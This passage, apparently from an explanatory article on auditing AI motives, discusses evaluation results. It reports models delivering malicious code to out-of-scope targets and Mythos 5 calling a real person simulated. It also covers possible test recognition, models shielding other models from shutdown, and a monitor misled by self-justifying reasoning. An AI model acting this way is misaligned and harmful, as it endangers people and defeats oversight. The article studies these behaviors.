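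The increase over time needs its own control, because language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. The researchers could show Mythos 5 the same record but attribute the attack to another agent. If it called the maintainer simulated just as often, the record would be enough to explain the answer. A lower rate would suggest that the model was justifying its own actions.

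Even if the researchers are right, this is an unusual kind of hidden objective. The developers gave the model the goal of completing its assigned task, but its answers don't reveal how much harm it will accept to do so. An auditor who relied on those answers would have predicted much better behavior than the replays showed.

### Why newer models attacked less

The 100 new scenarios raise a similar problem about good behavior. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never tried. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the decline among its models. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models recognized that their alignment was being tested and behaved accordingly.

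We can work out how much recognition the second explanation requires. Assume that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognizes a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. To bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to recognize the test in

1 − 0.003 / 0.60 = 99.5%

of runs. If it recognized fewer, something else must have improved as well. But counting suspicious remarks in a model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, yet identified one in 45% of its answers when the researchers asked about the purpose of the task afterwards. The later question may have suggested the answer, or the model may have recognized more than it wrote down.

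GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles as their reason for not attacking, while the other five models mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is weak evidence of restraint, because the model might attack if the obstacles were easier to overcome.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of runs, it wrote that its tools' output was fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. The targets were still outside the scope of its instructions.

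### The burden of proof

Some researchers think auditors are too quick to infer motives from behavior like this. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) compare research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They find that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Herbert Terrace, who led one of those projects, eventually concluded from video recordings that the chimpanzee Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers' signs. To avoid repeating these mistakes, researchers need control conditions and rival hypotheses before they describe a model as scheming.

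In one study, models acted to protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) quotes the University of California researchers as suggesting an aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models may instead have been reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people protect one another. They protected other models more often when they knew that those models existed, which fits either explanation. A better control would put something other than a model at risk, such as a valuable database. If the models protected the database just as often, solidarity would not be needed to explain their behavior.

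A concern with ruling out ordinary causes first is that a skeptic can always propose another one, and some proposals are too vague to test. "The model is imitating human text" fits resistance and compliance equally well, since people have written about both. An ordinary explanation should take priority over a motive only if it identifies a change that would stop the behavior. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation did this and passed its test. The hypothesis that Mythos 5 lacked evidence about its target also did this, but it failed its test.

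Skepticism can also lead auditors to dismiss warnings. Before July 2026, an evaluator could have excused an attack in a simulated environment because the model had stated, correctly, that its targets were simulated. But Mythos 5 made the same statement about a real person. OpenAI has found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, so such reasoning also occurs outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning cites a simulation.

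Automated monitors can make the same mistake, in effect accepting a model's own account of its actions as the ordinary cause. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

How much proof an auditor needs depends on how they plan to use it. AISI needed only evidence of what models had done to stop giving them internet access by default in these tests. A claim about motive requires more proof because it predicts what a model will do in untested situations. The auditor could decide in advance which ordinary explanations to test and what result would count against each. If those explanations fail, and the behavior also rises and falls with how much it would serve the suspected motive, a skeptic should have to name a specific alternative and a test for it.
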